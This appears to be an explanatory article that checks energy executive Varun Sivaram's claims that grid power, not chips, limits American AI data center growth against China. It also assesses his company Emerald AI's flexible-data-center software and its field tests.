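# Varun Sivaram on electricity as the limit on American AI leadership over China

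## Who is Varun Sivaram, and what does he say is holding back American AI?

Varun Sivaram is a physicist and energy executive who argues that electricity, rather than computer chips, limits how fast the United States can build artificial intelligence. Companies build AI models (training) and run them to answer users (inference) in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers. The biggest new sites draw a gigawatt (GW) or more. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Sivaram says American companies can get the chips for such sites but can't connect the sites to the grid in time, while China can connect them but can't get the chips. He proposes flexible data centers, which draw less power from the grid when asked, and he runs a company that sells the software for them.

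Sivaram spent most of his career working on energy production. According to *Varun Sivaram*, his profile at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), he studied engineering physics and international relations at Stanford and earned a doctorate at Oxford, where he worked on new kinds of solar cell. He became chief technology officer of ReNew Power, India's largest renewable energy producer. For the first two years of the Biden administration, he worked at the White House and State Department as managing director for clean energy and adviser to the climate envoy John Kerry. He then ran strategy and innovation at Ørsted, the offshore wind company, before returning to CFR, a foreign policy think tank. In MCJ's *Turning AI Data Centers Into Grid Allies with Emerald AI* (2026), a podcast interview, he describes coming to doubt that anyone could build power plants fast enough for AI, and turning to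 electricity demand instead. About ten years earlier, he had cut half a chapter from a book on solar energy about data centers that would move their computing to wherever the sun was shining.

Sivaram founded his company, Emerald AI, in November 2024 and announced it publicly in July 2025 with $24.5 million from investors, according to Axios' *Cleantech veteran hopes to "turn AI energy crisis on its head"*. It raised another $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion, Dina (2026) reported in *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*. The investors include Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and the power equipment makers Siemens and GE Vernova.

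Sivaram told the energy podcast Volts in 2026 that Emerald appeals to data centers mainly because it can get them a larger and faster grid connection. Owners can also earn money from demand response, in which users are paid or obliged to cut demand when the grid is strained, but he called those payments "far less lucrative". Savings on the power bill matter even less. He told MCJ that leaving AI chips idle for an hour costs a hundred times what the saved electricity is worth. The value of his product therefore depends on how long a customer would otherwise wait, and a developer who could get full power within a year would have little reason to buy it. This gives Sivaram a commercial interest in his figures on waiting times, which doesn't make them wrong but does make them the first to check.

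His position at CFR is a little unclear. The think tank's profile, in a copy from June 2026, still lists him as senior fellow for energy and climate, and discloses his Emerald role in the next sentence. That same month, on another podcast, Crux's *The trillion-dollar collision between AI and the grid* (2026), he called himself a CFR "member", which is different from a staff fellow. When he wrote for Fortune in September, the magazine identified him only as Emerald's founder and chief executive. Whatever his position at CFR, his recent statements are best read as those of a chief executive.

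### How a data center gets its power

A developer starts by asking the local utility for a certain number of megawatts. The utility then studies whether it could serve the new customer when demand on the grid is highest. Sivaram's example, in the MCJ interview, is a 200 MW data center in Phoenix on a summer afternoon with a million air conditioners running. The load at that moment, called peak demand, determines how much capacity the utility builds. If the existing system would fall short for even one hour, the developer has to wait while the utility upgrades it. The utility might restring a power line with heavier wire, build a substation, or enlarge a gas plant that runs only at peaks. The whole process of study, approval and construction is called grid connection, or interconnection.

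Sivaram doesn't think the utilities are being foolish. If the data center really is inflexible, he says, "the grid's doing the right thing".

In *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe much the same process but include more of its complications. Planners have often assumed that a data center draws its maximum power at all hours, including the system's peak, so a single application can trigger years of construction. Developers design and build a data center in six to twelve months, while the transmission projects to supply it typically take five to ten years. Many utilities have also had no standard procedure for large customers and have tended to evaluate them case by case, whereas new power plants go through a formal queue with defined studies.

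Developers respond by applying in several places at once, to see which utility can serve them soonest. This makes sense for each developer, but it slows the queue because utilities spend staff time on projects that will never exist, then redo the studies when the applicants withdraw. Powell and colleagues cite some analysts who estimate that there are as many as ten requests for every data center that will get built.

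This makes queue totals nearly useless as a measure of demand. Kahrl and Frick (2026) note in *Speed to Power* that the Texas utility Oncor had more than 180 GW of large users in its queue in May 2026. That is over twice what Sivaram has projected for all US data centers combined in 2030. Their figure for Georgia Power, more than 15 GW of large users already committed to taking service, is probably closer to real demand.

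### Three kinds of shortage

"America is short of power" could mean that the country can't generate enough energy over the year, or that the grid lacks capacity at the peak but has plenty to spare at other times. It could also mean that a particular site lacks permission to connect because the utility hasn't finished its study or the local upgrades.

A made-up region shows how far apart these are. Say its grid can deliver 100 GW, its peak demand is also 100 GW, and its average demand is 50 GW. Its grid utilization, the share of capacity in use on average over a year, is 50 percent. Over the 8,760 hours of a year its customers use 438 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a gigawatt for a thousand hours). Running flat out, the same equipment could in principle deliver twice that. A 1 GW data center operating nonstop needs about 9 terawatt-hours, a sliver of the unused half. Yet in the peak hour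 there is nothing left for it, so the utility must either build another gigawatt or make it wait. The way out is for the data center to accept curtailment, a temporary cut in the power it draws, during the few hours that cause the trouble. (Real grids keep reserves, and plants need fuel and repairs, so the true slack is smaller.)

When Sivaram calls power the bottleneck, he mostly means peak capacity and permission to connect. "America already has plenty of excess generation," he told MCJ, except at rare peak moments in each local grid. This is consistent with his February 2025 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, which drew on a Duke University estimate that the existing system had room for roughly 100 GW of flexible data centers. He wrote that flexibility would "buy time" for sensible investment over the coming decade, whereas a hasty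 build-out would raise bills and turn the public against AI. Chris Gillett, who has no software to sell, makes a similar diagnosis in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026), arguing that the country has the electricity but has difficulty getting it to the right places.

Sivaram's figures for how much of the grid is in use have changed. Late in 2024 he said it was "only 33 percent utilized", but his Fortune article *Data centers can be good citizens* (September 2026) put the figure at 50 percent. American grids did not fill up that much in under two years, so the two figures must measure different things, which matters when estimating how much capacity is left. Cutting demand at the peak also has limits. It directly addresses a shortage of peak capacity, but it gets a site connected sooner only if the utility agrees to study that site as a flexible one, and it does not clear a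 backlog of unread applications.

Sivaram's case against a massive build-out covers only the next several years. In the MCJ interview, he predicted that AI would eventually use more energy than everything else combined, "by orders of magnitude", and would need far more generation. That long-term view puts him, if anything, at the extreme end of those who want more power plants.

### His account of American demand

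Sivaram's earliest full statement of this argument is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Dirty Energy Powering AI*, a podcast episode that is undated but refers to Donald Trump's cabinet choices after the 2024 election. In contrast to China, he said, "We are constrained by power." He estimated that American data centers drew about 25 GW and used about 4 percent of the country's electricity, and that by 2030 these figures would rise to as much as 80 GW and 10 to 12 percent. The percentages are reasonably consistent with those of Powell and colleagues, who give 4.4 percent for 2023 and project 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028, though his forecast is toward the high end of their range.

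He listed several ways to supply all this cleanly, including clean firm power (low-carbon electricity available at any hour, such as nuclear or geothermal) and on-site generation (power plants at the data center itself, with or without a grid connection). He also wanted more transmission lines. He found data center flexibility the "most exciting" option. The host introduced him as a CFR fellow and did not mention Emerald, which he was founding at about that time, though the February 2025 post did disclose it.

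By October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly wanted 250 GW for data centers worldwide by 2033. When Colvin (2025) asked about this for *Companies like OpenAI are sucking up power at a historic rate*, Sivaram said "there is no way today" that existing grids and plants could supply it. But he also said that if all AI data centers were flexible less than 2 percent of the time, "we could achieve Sam Altman's global goal today". Both remarks can be true only if the shortage occurs entirely at times of peak demand. Even then, the second seems doubtful, because Altman's plan would use roughly all the world's spare capacity for one company. Sivaram puts that capacity at 100 GW or more in the United States and, as he told Crux, more than double that worldwide.

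In 2026 he settled on a simpler comparison. He told Crux that developers want to bring 50 GW online in the United States by 2028, but only 25 GW can get built. The same numbers appear in *From our latest Radical Talks episode with Varun Sivaram*, published by Radical Ventures, an investor in Emerald. Neither gives a source. The lower number is hard to reconcile with an outside forecast, *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts 21 GW of new American data centers in 2026 alone.

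Ontiveros and colleagues agree with Sivaram that the grid can't add capacity fast enough, but they expect on-site generation to power well over half of new data centers from 2028. Sivaram told MCJ that perhaps 10 percent of new AI capacity over the next decade would truly be off the grid, or in space. Part of the gap is due to definitions, since a site with its own gas plant may also keep a grid connection. But if Ontiveros and colleagues are even roughly right, a slow grid will push American data centers onto private gas plants more than it will stop them, which weakens the claim that only half of them can get built. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that developers are already planning such plants because of grid delays.

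### How long is the wait?

Of the figures Sivaram cites, the wait for a grid connection has grown the most. In the 2024 podcast he said that Dominion Energy, the utility in Northern Virginia, needed "more than seven years" to connect a data center of 100 MW or more. He repeated that figure in February 2025, and a year later the utility in his Phoenix example was also quoting seven years. In June 2026 he told Crux that utilities were telling customers to wait ten years. In the Volts interview he said that a new data center is "waiting in a queue for 12 years" and that an existing one that wants to go from 50 to 75 MW waits ten. In his September 2026 article he wrote that a new data center "can wait a decade or more".

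Dominion's own estimate was lower than the "more than seven" years Sivaram attributed to it. The company said in August 2024 that connections would take one to three years longer than the previous three to four. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024) put the total at roughly four to seven years. The delay applied only to requests above 100 MW that Dominion had not already evaluated.

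The 12-year figure probably comes from Google. *Google Executive Warns US Power Grid Isn't Keeping Up* (Gairola, 2026) reports that Marsden Hanna, the company's head of climate policy, told a Washington audience in January 2026 that one utility had quoted "12 years to study the interconnection timeline". Hanna did not name the utility and offered its answer as an extreme, calling it "sort of wild". Taken literally, the 12 years covers the study and not the construction. Hanna also said that waits exceed a decade in some areas, so Sivaram's "can wait a decade or more" is defensible as a description of the bad cases.

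Powell and colleagues give five to seven years or more for upgrades and connection in a more ordinary bad case. Ten years is the upper end of their range for building new transmission. They also recall a developer who said that, a few years earlier, his company could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year, so even the lower figures show a large deterioration.

No one can work out the average wait from public information. The best-known American queue data, in Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), cover power plants waiting to connect to the grid, not electricity customers. For large users, Powell and colleagues found little public information about which projects are waiting, how big they are or how they are progressing.

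Dominion's figures at least show the scale of the backlog in the most crowded market. Its chief executive told S&P Global that the company had connected about 1 GW of data centers a year for three years, up from 100 to 200 MW a year a decade earlier. By August 2026 it had more than 53 GW under contract, based on totals in Oladimeji (2026). Connecting all of that at 1 GW a year would take roughly 50 years, so either Dominion will have to work much faster or much of that capacity will never be connected.

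## Is power, rather than chips, what limits the United States in competing with China?

Sivaram says Chinese developers don't wait as long as American ones for grid connections, so the delays put the United States at a disadvantage. In his interview with Radical Ventures, he said that China has "a chips problem", while the United States has "an energy problem, not a chips problem." He made the same contrast in late 2024 on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, saying that China "can power as many data centers as it needs to" but lacks high-end chips, partly because of American export controls.

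Saying that power, rather than chips, limits the United States conflates three claims. It is well established that power slows the construction of American data centers. It is doubtful that power limits American AI more than anything else does. Whether a power shortage could make the United States lose its lead depends mostly on how many chips China can get.

### The 400 GW forecast

The Radical Ventures article compares 400 GW of spare Chinese capacity by 2030 with the 50 GW of data centers that American developers want within three years, of which the grid can support about half.

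The Chinese number almost certainly comes from Goldman Sachs. As Murtaugh (2025) reported in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*, the bank's analysts forecast in November 2025 that China would have about 400 GW to spare by 2030, triple what they expected all the world's data centers to need. China had been building power plants rapidly since shortages in 2021 and 2022, and the analysts expected its surplus to keep growing.

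Comparing 400 GW with 25 GW is misleading, though. Goldman's 400 GW is all of China's spare generating capacity, which factories and electric cars can use too, while the 25 GW is the new data center load that the American grid can connect in three years. The Duke University estimate that Sivaram cites, of roughly 100 GW of room on the existing American grid, is a closer equivalent. It is still imperfect, because it counts only room for users who accept occasional power cuts, but it makes China's advantage look more like four to one than sixteen to one.

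The 50 GW matches a 2025 forecast by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that American AI would need at least that much by 2028, though nothing shows that Sivaram took his figure from there. Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the United States will add barely 15 GW a year of capacity that planners can count on. Over three years that makes 45 GW, which data centers must share with factories and every other new user. Sivaram's "about half", or 25 GW, is therefore a fair guess at what the grid can support, though developers may be able to build more with their own power plants.

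### What each country has been adding

China is building far more generating capacity than the United States. For 2024, the Chinese total comes from an analyst at the research group Climate Energy Finance, cited in the Delaware Valley Journal, and the American total comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), as reported by Renewables Now. For 2025, the Chinese figure comes from the China Electricity Council, as 丁, 孙 and 杨 (2026) reported for state television in *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*, and the American figure comes from the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

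| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 429 GW | 48.6 GW | 9 to 1 |
| Added in 2025 | 550 GW | 53 GW | 10 to 1 |
| Added in 2025, leaving out wind, solar and batteries | about 109 GW | under 11 GW | at least 10 to 1 |

The totals overstate how much power either grid can reliably supply to a data center, because most of the new capacity is wind and solar. The State Council of China reports that wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of the country's capacity in 2025 but produced 22 percent of its electricity. On average, a gigawatt of wind or solar therefore generated about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of other capacity.

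Annual output matters less to a utility than output during the hours when supply is tightest. Planners therefore use effective load carrying capability, which estimates how much more demand the grid can reliably serve when a plant is added. Solar scores poorly, and its score falls as more is built. All the panels in a region produce at the same time of day, so once they cover the afternoon, the risk of a shortage moves to the evening, and another panel does almost nothing to reduce it. Batteries have a similar problem, because once there are enough four-hour batteries to cover four-hour shortages, the remaining risk is of longer ones.

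But this discount applies in both countries. The last row of the table takes out wind, solar and batteries, and China still comes out at least ten times ahead. (The American figure there includes some wind, so the true gap is wider.)

Other Chinese figures suggest that the country has spare generating capacity. New output from wind, solar and biomass covered 97.1 percent of the growth in electricity use, according to 丁 and colleagues, so most of the new coal and gas plants could serve as reserve. Xinhua (2026) reports that the average Chinese power plant ran for 3,119 hours in 2025, which is 36 percent of the year and 312 hours less than in 2024. Some of that drop reflects the growing number of solar panels, which are idle at night, but running hours also fall when capacity grows faster than demand.

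China also added 47,529 km of high-voltage lines in 2025, nearly 14,000 km more than it added in 2024, and spent 639.5 billion yuan on its grid.

Sivaram attributed China's advantage more to developers' ability to get power than to its price. He said on the 2024 podcast that Chinese power prices were "steadily approaching" the lowest rates that American industry pays, which implies that the cheapest American power still cost less.

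People who work on AI in China seem to agree. After touring the country's AI hubs in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote on X that her hosts treated energy as a "solved problem", as Fortune (2025) reported. In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, Ma cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that by 2030 China's AI sector will need only 1 to 5 percent of the power the country added in the past five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the United States. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* supports this general picture, since China added nine times that 60 GW in generating capacity in 2025 alone.

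### Why spare power doesn't make up for missing chips

A data center's computing output is roughly its power supply multiplied by the number of calculations its chips perform per unit of energy. If Chinese chips performed a third as many calculations per unit of energy as American ones, a Chinese developer would need three times the power for the same work. China could probably supply it, which is one reason its power surplus matters. Ma concludes that China needs more efficiency, not more generation.

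Extra power can make up for inefficient chips only if there are enough chips to use it. Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, draws up to 700 watts. Chips account for about 40 percent of the power used in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and cooling and other equipment use the rest. At that rate, a data center with 600,000 H200s would need about 1 GW. Using all of China's forecast surplus of 400 GW would take more than 200 million of them.

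The figure of 600,000 is the actual number of H200s sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had restricted such chips since 2022, then relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

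So by late 2026 Beijing's own policy was partly responsible for China's shortage of chips. The government wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even while they are short of computing power. It did let some chips in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

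Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips abroad. Some had been renting them in Southeast Asian data centers, which can't draw on China's spare electricity. A Commerce Department rule issued on November 16 requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five more countries, as Johnson (2026) also reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Three days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

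The main uncertainty is how many chips China can make for itself. According to James's headline, Chinese-made chips are cornering the domestic market, but imports can barely enter that market, so a large share of it is little evidence of how many chips China makes or how good they are. For now, Sivaram's description of China fits the evidence well.

### How much power slows American construction

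His description of the United States is harder to assess. Power certainly causes delays. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common case in which a utility agrees to supply, say, 500 MW in 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. Utilities often pay no penalty for the delay.

The customer can lose a fortune. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a gigawatt used for inference can earn $100 billion a year. On that figure, a two-year delay to a 500 MW site could cost about $100 billion in revenue. (Both analyses come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market, and the revenue estimate is for the best-placed companies.)

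The shortage is also spreading. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate spare capacity as the supply planners can count on minus peak demand and the reserve each region must hold. By that measure, the country's spare capacity is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. In PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, the auction for 2027–28 secured a reserve of 14.4 percent, about 6.5 GW short of the 20 percent target. American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, but according to EIA, 79 percent of it was solar and batteries and only 6.3 GW was gas.

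Some accounts overstate the delays. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis, which tracks sites building by building and with satellite images, rejects such claims and expects 21 GW to open this year. The NYU piece is more useful on equipment. Transformers that once took 24 to 30 months to arrive now take four or five years. China is the world's largest producer of them, so America's energy problem is partly a manufacturing problem.

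### Building a private power plant

Developers who can't wait for the grid can generate their own electricity. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for a 1 GW site costs about $5 billion, which the most successful AI companies could earn back from about 20 days of inference revenue. Such a company will readily pay double to get power a year sooner.

Private plants are also easier to justify now that AI companies tolerate more downtime. The grid's great advantage used to be its reliability, which was expensive to match on site because it required many spare generators. Meta is aiming for only 99 percent uptime at many of its new data centers, according to Ontiveros and colleagues, which allows about 88 hours a year without power. That makes a private plant much cheaper to build. It also suggests that some AI sites could accept occasional requests to cut their use of grid power, as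 Sivaram proposes. However, Ontiveros and colleagues expect most big developers to prefer on-site power because it lets them control the timetable.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment to power AI, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI was about to open a 1.4 GW campus in Texas that runs on more than five hundred gas engines. Yet only about 3 GW of American data center capacity will be running on private power by the end of 2026. Late permits and pipelines have delayed large projects, skilled workers are scarce, and some buyers are already reselling turbines from projects that failed.

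Sivaram has long regarded going off the grid as expensive. On the 2024 podcast, he described a site with batteries and a gas turbine, and said that capturing the turbine's carbon would add to the cost. He is right, but the expense does little to deter a company that expects to recover it in weeks and has no plan to capture the carbon.

Sivaram has a better argument about the cost to everyone else. In the Radical Ventures interview, he warned that data centers could become "islands" that hollow out the public grid and raise costs for all. The clearest example, which he gave in 2024, is Amazon's plan to take power directly from an existing nuclear plant. Federal regulators objected that other customers would have to pay to replace that power. Texas has since found a compromise for such deals. In the two deals it had approved by May 2026, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup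 when the grid operator asks, and the power plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

A new gas plant, by contrast, takes nothing directly from existing customers. A data center that never joins the grid doesn't contribute to the grid's upkeep, but it doesn't require upgrades either. It raises other people's bills only if it drives up the price of gas, labor or equipment. But pollution from the plant may harm neighbors. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) recounts how nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that worsens lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines there.

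Sivaram also objects that private plants could take turbines and transformers that utilities need. Utilities face waits of three to four years for both. But developers have reduced the demand for turbines by buying other machines, such as fuel cells and the large piston engines at OpenAI's site. Holbrook and colleagues report that the number of manufacturers with big off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year, and Ontiveros and colleagues say the turbine shortage "proved far easier" to overcome than many had feared. Sivaram's objection is stronger for transformers, because no similar alternative to them has appeared yet.

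### Is power the tightest limit?

Several respected sources say power is the limit. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing, but it takes this as a premise and doesn't try to prove it. Works in Progress also names electricity as the main bottleneck, but says the difficulty is connecting data centers, not a shortage of energy.

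Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, is less worried about power. A newsletter it published in December 2025 carried the summary "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky, writing for the group in July 2026, says American power production will "probably" keep up with data centers. Electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs, so anyone who can afford the chips can also pay a premium for power. Ostrovsky's example is xAI, which brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

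The disagreement is partly about what counts as a limit. Power is a binding constraint if adding power alone would let companies build more. That is plainly the case at a single site in Virginia. But a company whose site lacks power can often send its chips to another state or run them on gas, so nationally the shortage affects where chips go and what they cost to run more than how many are in use. These alternatives are limited, though. With 3 GW of private power running in a year when 21 GW of data centers open, most of the industry still depends on the grid.

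Hardware can run short in America too. Demand from AI data centers made memory chips scarce in 2026, and AI chips can't work without memory. The shortage has also raised the prices of phones and computers, so it is only weak evidence that memory is holding back data centers. But it suggests that "not a chips problem" is too simple. If utilities connected every waiting data center tomorrow, developers might struggle to find enough memory for them all.

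Forecasts of demand might also be wrong. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry expected information technology to need half the country's electricity by 2020, which proved far too high. He warns that today's forecasts could lead to an overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a good reason to doubt any precise figure for 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt present demand, since the power needs of data centers have been roughly doubling every year and companies have placed binding orders for the plants to supply them.

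### Could it cost the United States its lead?

Goldman's Samantha Dart made the boldest claim, saying in January 2026 that power constraints may ultimately let China pull ahead in AI, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). The United States had 44 percent of the world's data center capacity when Goldman made its 2025 forecast, and China had about a quarter. Those shares cover data centers of every kind, so they are weak evidence of who has more of the advanced chips that AI needs.

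Dart's scenario requires American construction to slow badly and China to obtain tens of millions of efficient chips. Private gas plants make the slowdown less likely, and for now both governments are keeping the best chips out of China. But if Chinese factories learn to mass-produce good AI chips, the country could power them almost at once, while an American developer might still be waiting for a transformer. Sivaram's warning is therefore more convincing for the 2030s than for the next two or three years, the period his 50 GW and 25 GW figures cover.

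## Can flexible data centers make room on the existing grid?

Sivaram's 100 GW figure is based on a Duke University estimate in *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses nine years of hourly demand data from 22 regional grids that together serve 95 percent of the country's peak demand.

For each grid, the researchers took the highest summer and winter demand between 2016 and 2024 as the limits on what it could serve in those seasons. They then added an imaginary block of new demand, the same size in every hour of the year. Whenever total demand exceeded the limit, the new users had to cut the excess. If existing demand in some hour is D, the new block is N and the limit is P, the cut is D + N − P, or zero when that is negative. The year's total cuts divided by 8,760 × N, the most the new users could have consumed, is the share of energy they lose. The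 researchers then searched for the N that produced a chosen average loss.

| Share of yearly energy given up | New demand that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Sivaram uses the 0.5 percent row. A 100 MW data center running at full power all year would consume 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). Half a percent of that is 4,380 MWh, which it could save by cutting its demand by 25 MW for about 175 hours. Cutting ten times as much energy makes room for only about twice as much new demand.

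### What the 100 GW figure leaves out

The 25 percent cut is an average. In 40 percent of the hours with a cut, the new data centers would have to drop more than a quarter of their demand, and in 12 percent they would have to drop more than half. In the hour that set a region's record, existing demand alone reaches the limit, so under the study's rules the new data centers could draw no power. A new data center that could never cut more than 25 percent would therefore push demand over the limit in the worst hours, although Sivaram told Latitude Media in August 2025 that the study suggested 25 percent as "a minimum threshold" for unlocking all this capacity.

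The depth of power cuts is less of a problem for existing data centers that want to expand. In a 2026 interview, also with Latitude Media, Sivaram gave the example of a 200 MW site that grows to 230 MW. If only the extra 30 MW has to be flexible, the site can give up all of it by cutting its total power use by 13 percent.

Norris and colleagues also left out the transmission network. A region can have enough power plants while the lines to a particular site are overloaded, and they say their results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of what could connect. They also didn't model how quickly power plants can change their output. Some of their other choices make the estimate too low. For example, they ignored the reserve capacity that utilities keep above the record peak, although PJM's recent shortfall suggests that this reserve is small in some places.

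The spare capacity isn't necessarily where developers want it. The study finds about 18 GW in all of PJM at the 0.5 percent level. Dominion, one utility in PJM, has three times that much data center capacity under contract.

Sivaram has tended to omit these caveats. In his February 2025 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that the 100 GW would need no upgrades to power supply or delivery. In a June 2026 World Economic Forum article, *Is AI the energy technology the world has been waiting for?*, he wrote that the grid could absorb several years of AI growth "without a single new transmission line". The study doesn't support either statement. Its lead author told a House subcommittee that the country would still need new peaking capacity and a bigger grid (Norris, 2025, *Congressional Testimony of Tyler H. Norris of Duke University*). Like Sivaram, he presented flexibility as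 a way to buy time.

Sivaram's June article also called the Duke analysis independent, but he had told Latitude Media in 2025 that Norris advises Emerald. The calculation uses public data, so anyone can check it. Outside engineers share the concern about location. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), of the University of Alberta, write in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that a region with plenty of energy may still have little dependable capacity where a data center would connect.

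### Three ways to cut demand

On Volts, Sivaram described flexibility in time, in place and in resources.

Flexibility in time means doing the work later or more slowly. Software can lower the power limit on each GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, so that it does fewer calculations per second. A small cut in power usually reduces output by a smaller percentage. Software can also give a job fewer GPUs or pause it. Before pausing, a training job saves a copy of its progress, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume from the same point.

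Spatial flexibility means sending work to another data center. A chatbot query can travel hundreds of miles with a delay the user barely notices. But the other data center needs spare chips as well as spare power, and spare chips are expensive to keep.

Flexibility in resources lets a data center draw less from the grid without changing its computing, because a battery or generator at the site supplies some of the power. Many sites already have diesel generators for emergencies, but their air pollution permits often forbid regular use.

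A data center can therefore be flexible without software that adjusts its computing. Nvidia defines the term just as broadly. Parker (2026) counts stored power and paired generation alongside shifted computing in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, which announces a new industry group. So Sivaram could be right about flexible data centers even if most of them never buy his product.

Emerald's Conductor software is meant to coordinate all three. The utility sends a request stating how much to cut, when to start, how long to hold the cut and how quickly to ramp down and back up. Conductor checks which jobs are running and uses a simulator to predict how much power each possible change would save. It then sends commands, measures the result and adjusts.

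Customers tag their jobs in advance to show how much Conductor may slow them. Emerald's first field test used four levels of tags. Jobs at the strictest level could not be slowed, while the others could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average output over three to six hours. Customers can also specify whether Conductor may pause a job or move it elsewhere. Conductor can slow the most flexible jobs first, which affects the fewest customers, or spread the slowdown across all the jobs that can tolerate it.

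### What Emerald's tests found

Emerald and its partners ran all of the tests below and reported the results. One partner, Nvidia, is an investor in Emerald. But the partners also include utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research group, and these had their own reasons to find out whether the software works.

The Phoenix test took place in May 2025 on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data center. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) report in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that the cluster cut its power by 25 percent for three hours during the peaks of two local utilities. The utilities' requirements included ramping over 15 minutes and not surging above the earlier level afterward. The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in total, and no job slowed more than its tag allowed. Sivaram told Latitude Media that one run achieved a 40 percent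 cut.

These results are good, but the test was easier than it sounds. The team profiled each job beforehand, so the software had data on how each one would respond. Most of the training jobs carried the loosest tag, which let them run at half speed and still pass. The team also measured power only at the GPUs. If GPUs use about 40 percent of a data center's power, as Epoch AI estimates, and no other power use falls, a 25 percent cut in GPU power lowers the site's total by just 10 percent. Power for cooling would fall too, so the true figure is probably between 10 and 25 percent.

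The London test corrected some of these weaknesses. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*. The test ran for five days on 96 newer GPUs that drew 130 kilowatts, and the team checked the chips' own power readings against meters on the server racks. The software did not know in advance which jobs would arrive. National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and the research institute sent requests to cut power, sometimes without warning. The cluster cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds, and held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. The highest-priority jobs kept nearly all of their speed, while less urgent ones slowed down.

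The London cluster met every power target and ramp limit in 22 grid events. Sivaram says it met "over 200 grid events", but that figure counts each target and limit separately.

Williams and colleagues also tested moving work from Virginia to Chicago, using two clusters of 80 GPUs each. When they limited power in Virginia for three hours, about 10 percent of its requests went to Chicago. The average wait for the first word of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds in Virginia, and briefly spiked in Chicago until more GPUs came into use there. A benchmarking program generated the requests, though the paper's introduction calls them "live inference traffic". Chicago and northern Virginia are both in PJM, so moving work between them can relieve Virginia's local lines but does little for a shortage across PJM.

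A later test in Hillsboro, Oregon, used Nvidia's latest chips and drew less than a megawatt. The Volts host, David Roberts, had read Emerald's report and asked Sivaram about several problems. The software could not reach or measure some of the computing nodes, so it had to assume they were running at full power and cut the others' power further. Sending commands to many nodes at once also congested the control network. Roberts added that Emerald had acknowledged not measuring how much the jobs slowed down, and had relied on Nvidia's word that their performance was acceptable. Sivaram replied by citing measurements from London and other tests.

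By that interview in 2026, Emerald was controlling a whole data center of several megawatts. During the site's first cut in power use, its power briefly rose back above the utility's limit. Sivaram said his team had fixed the fault, and that the site had since completed a 24-hour cut meant to simulate a failed substation. He didn't give figures for the effect on customers' work.

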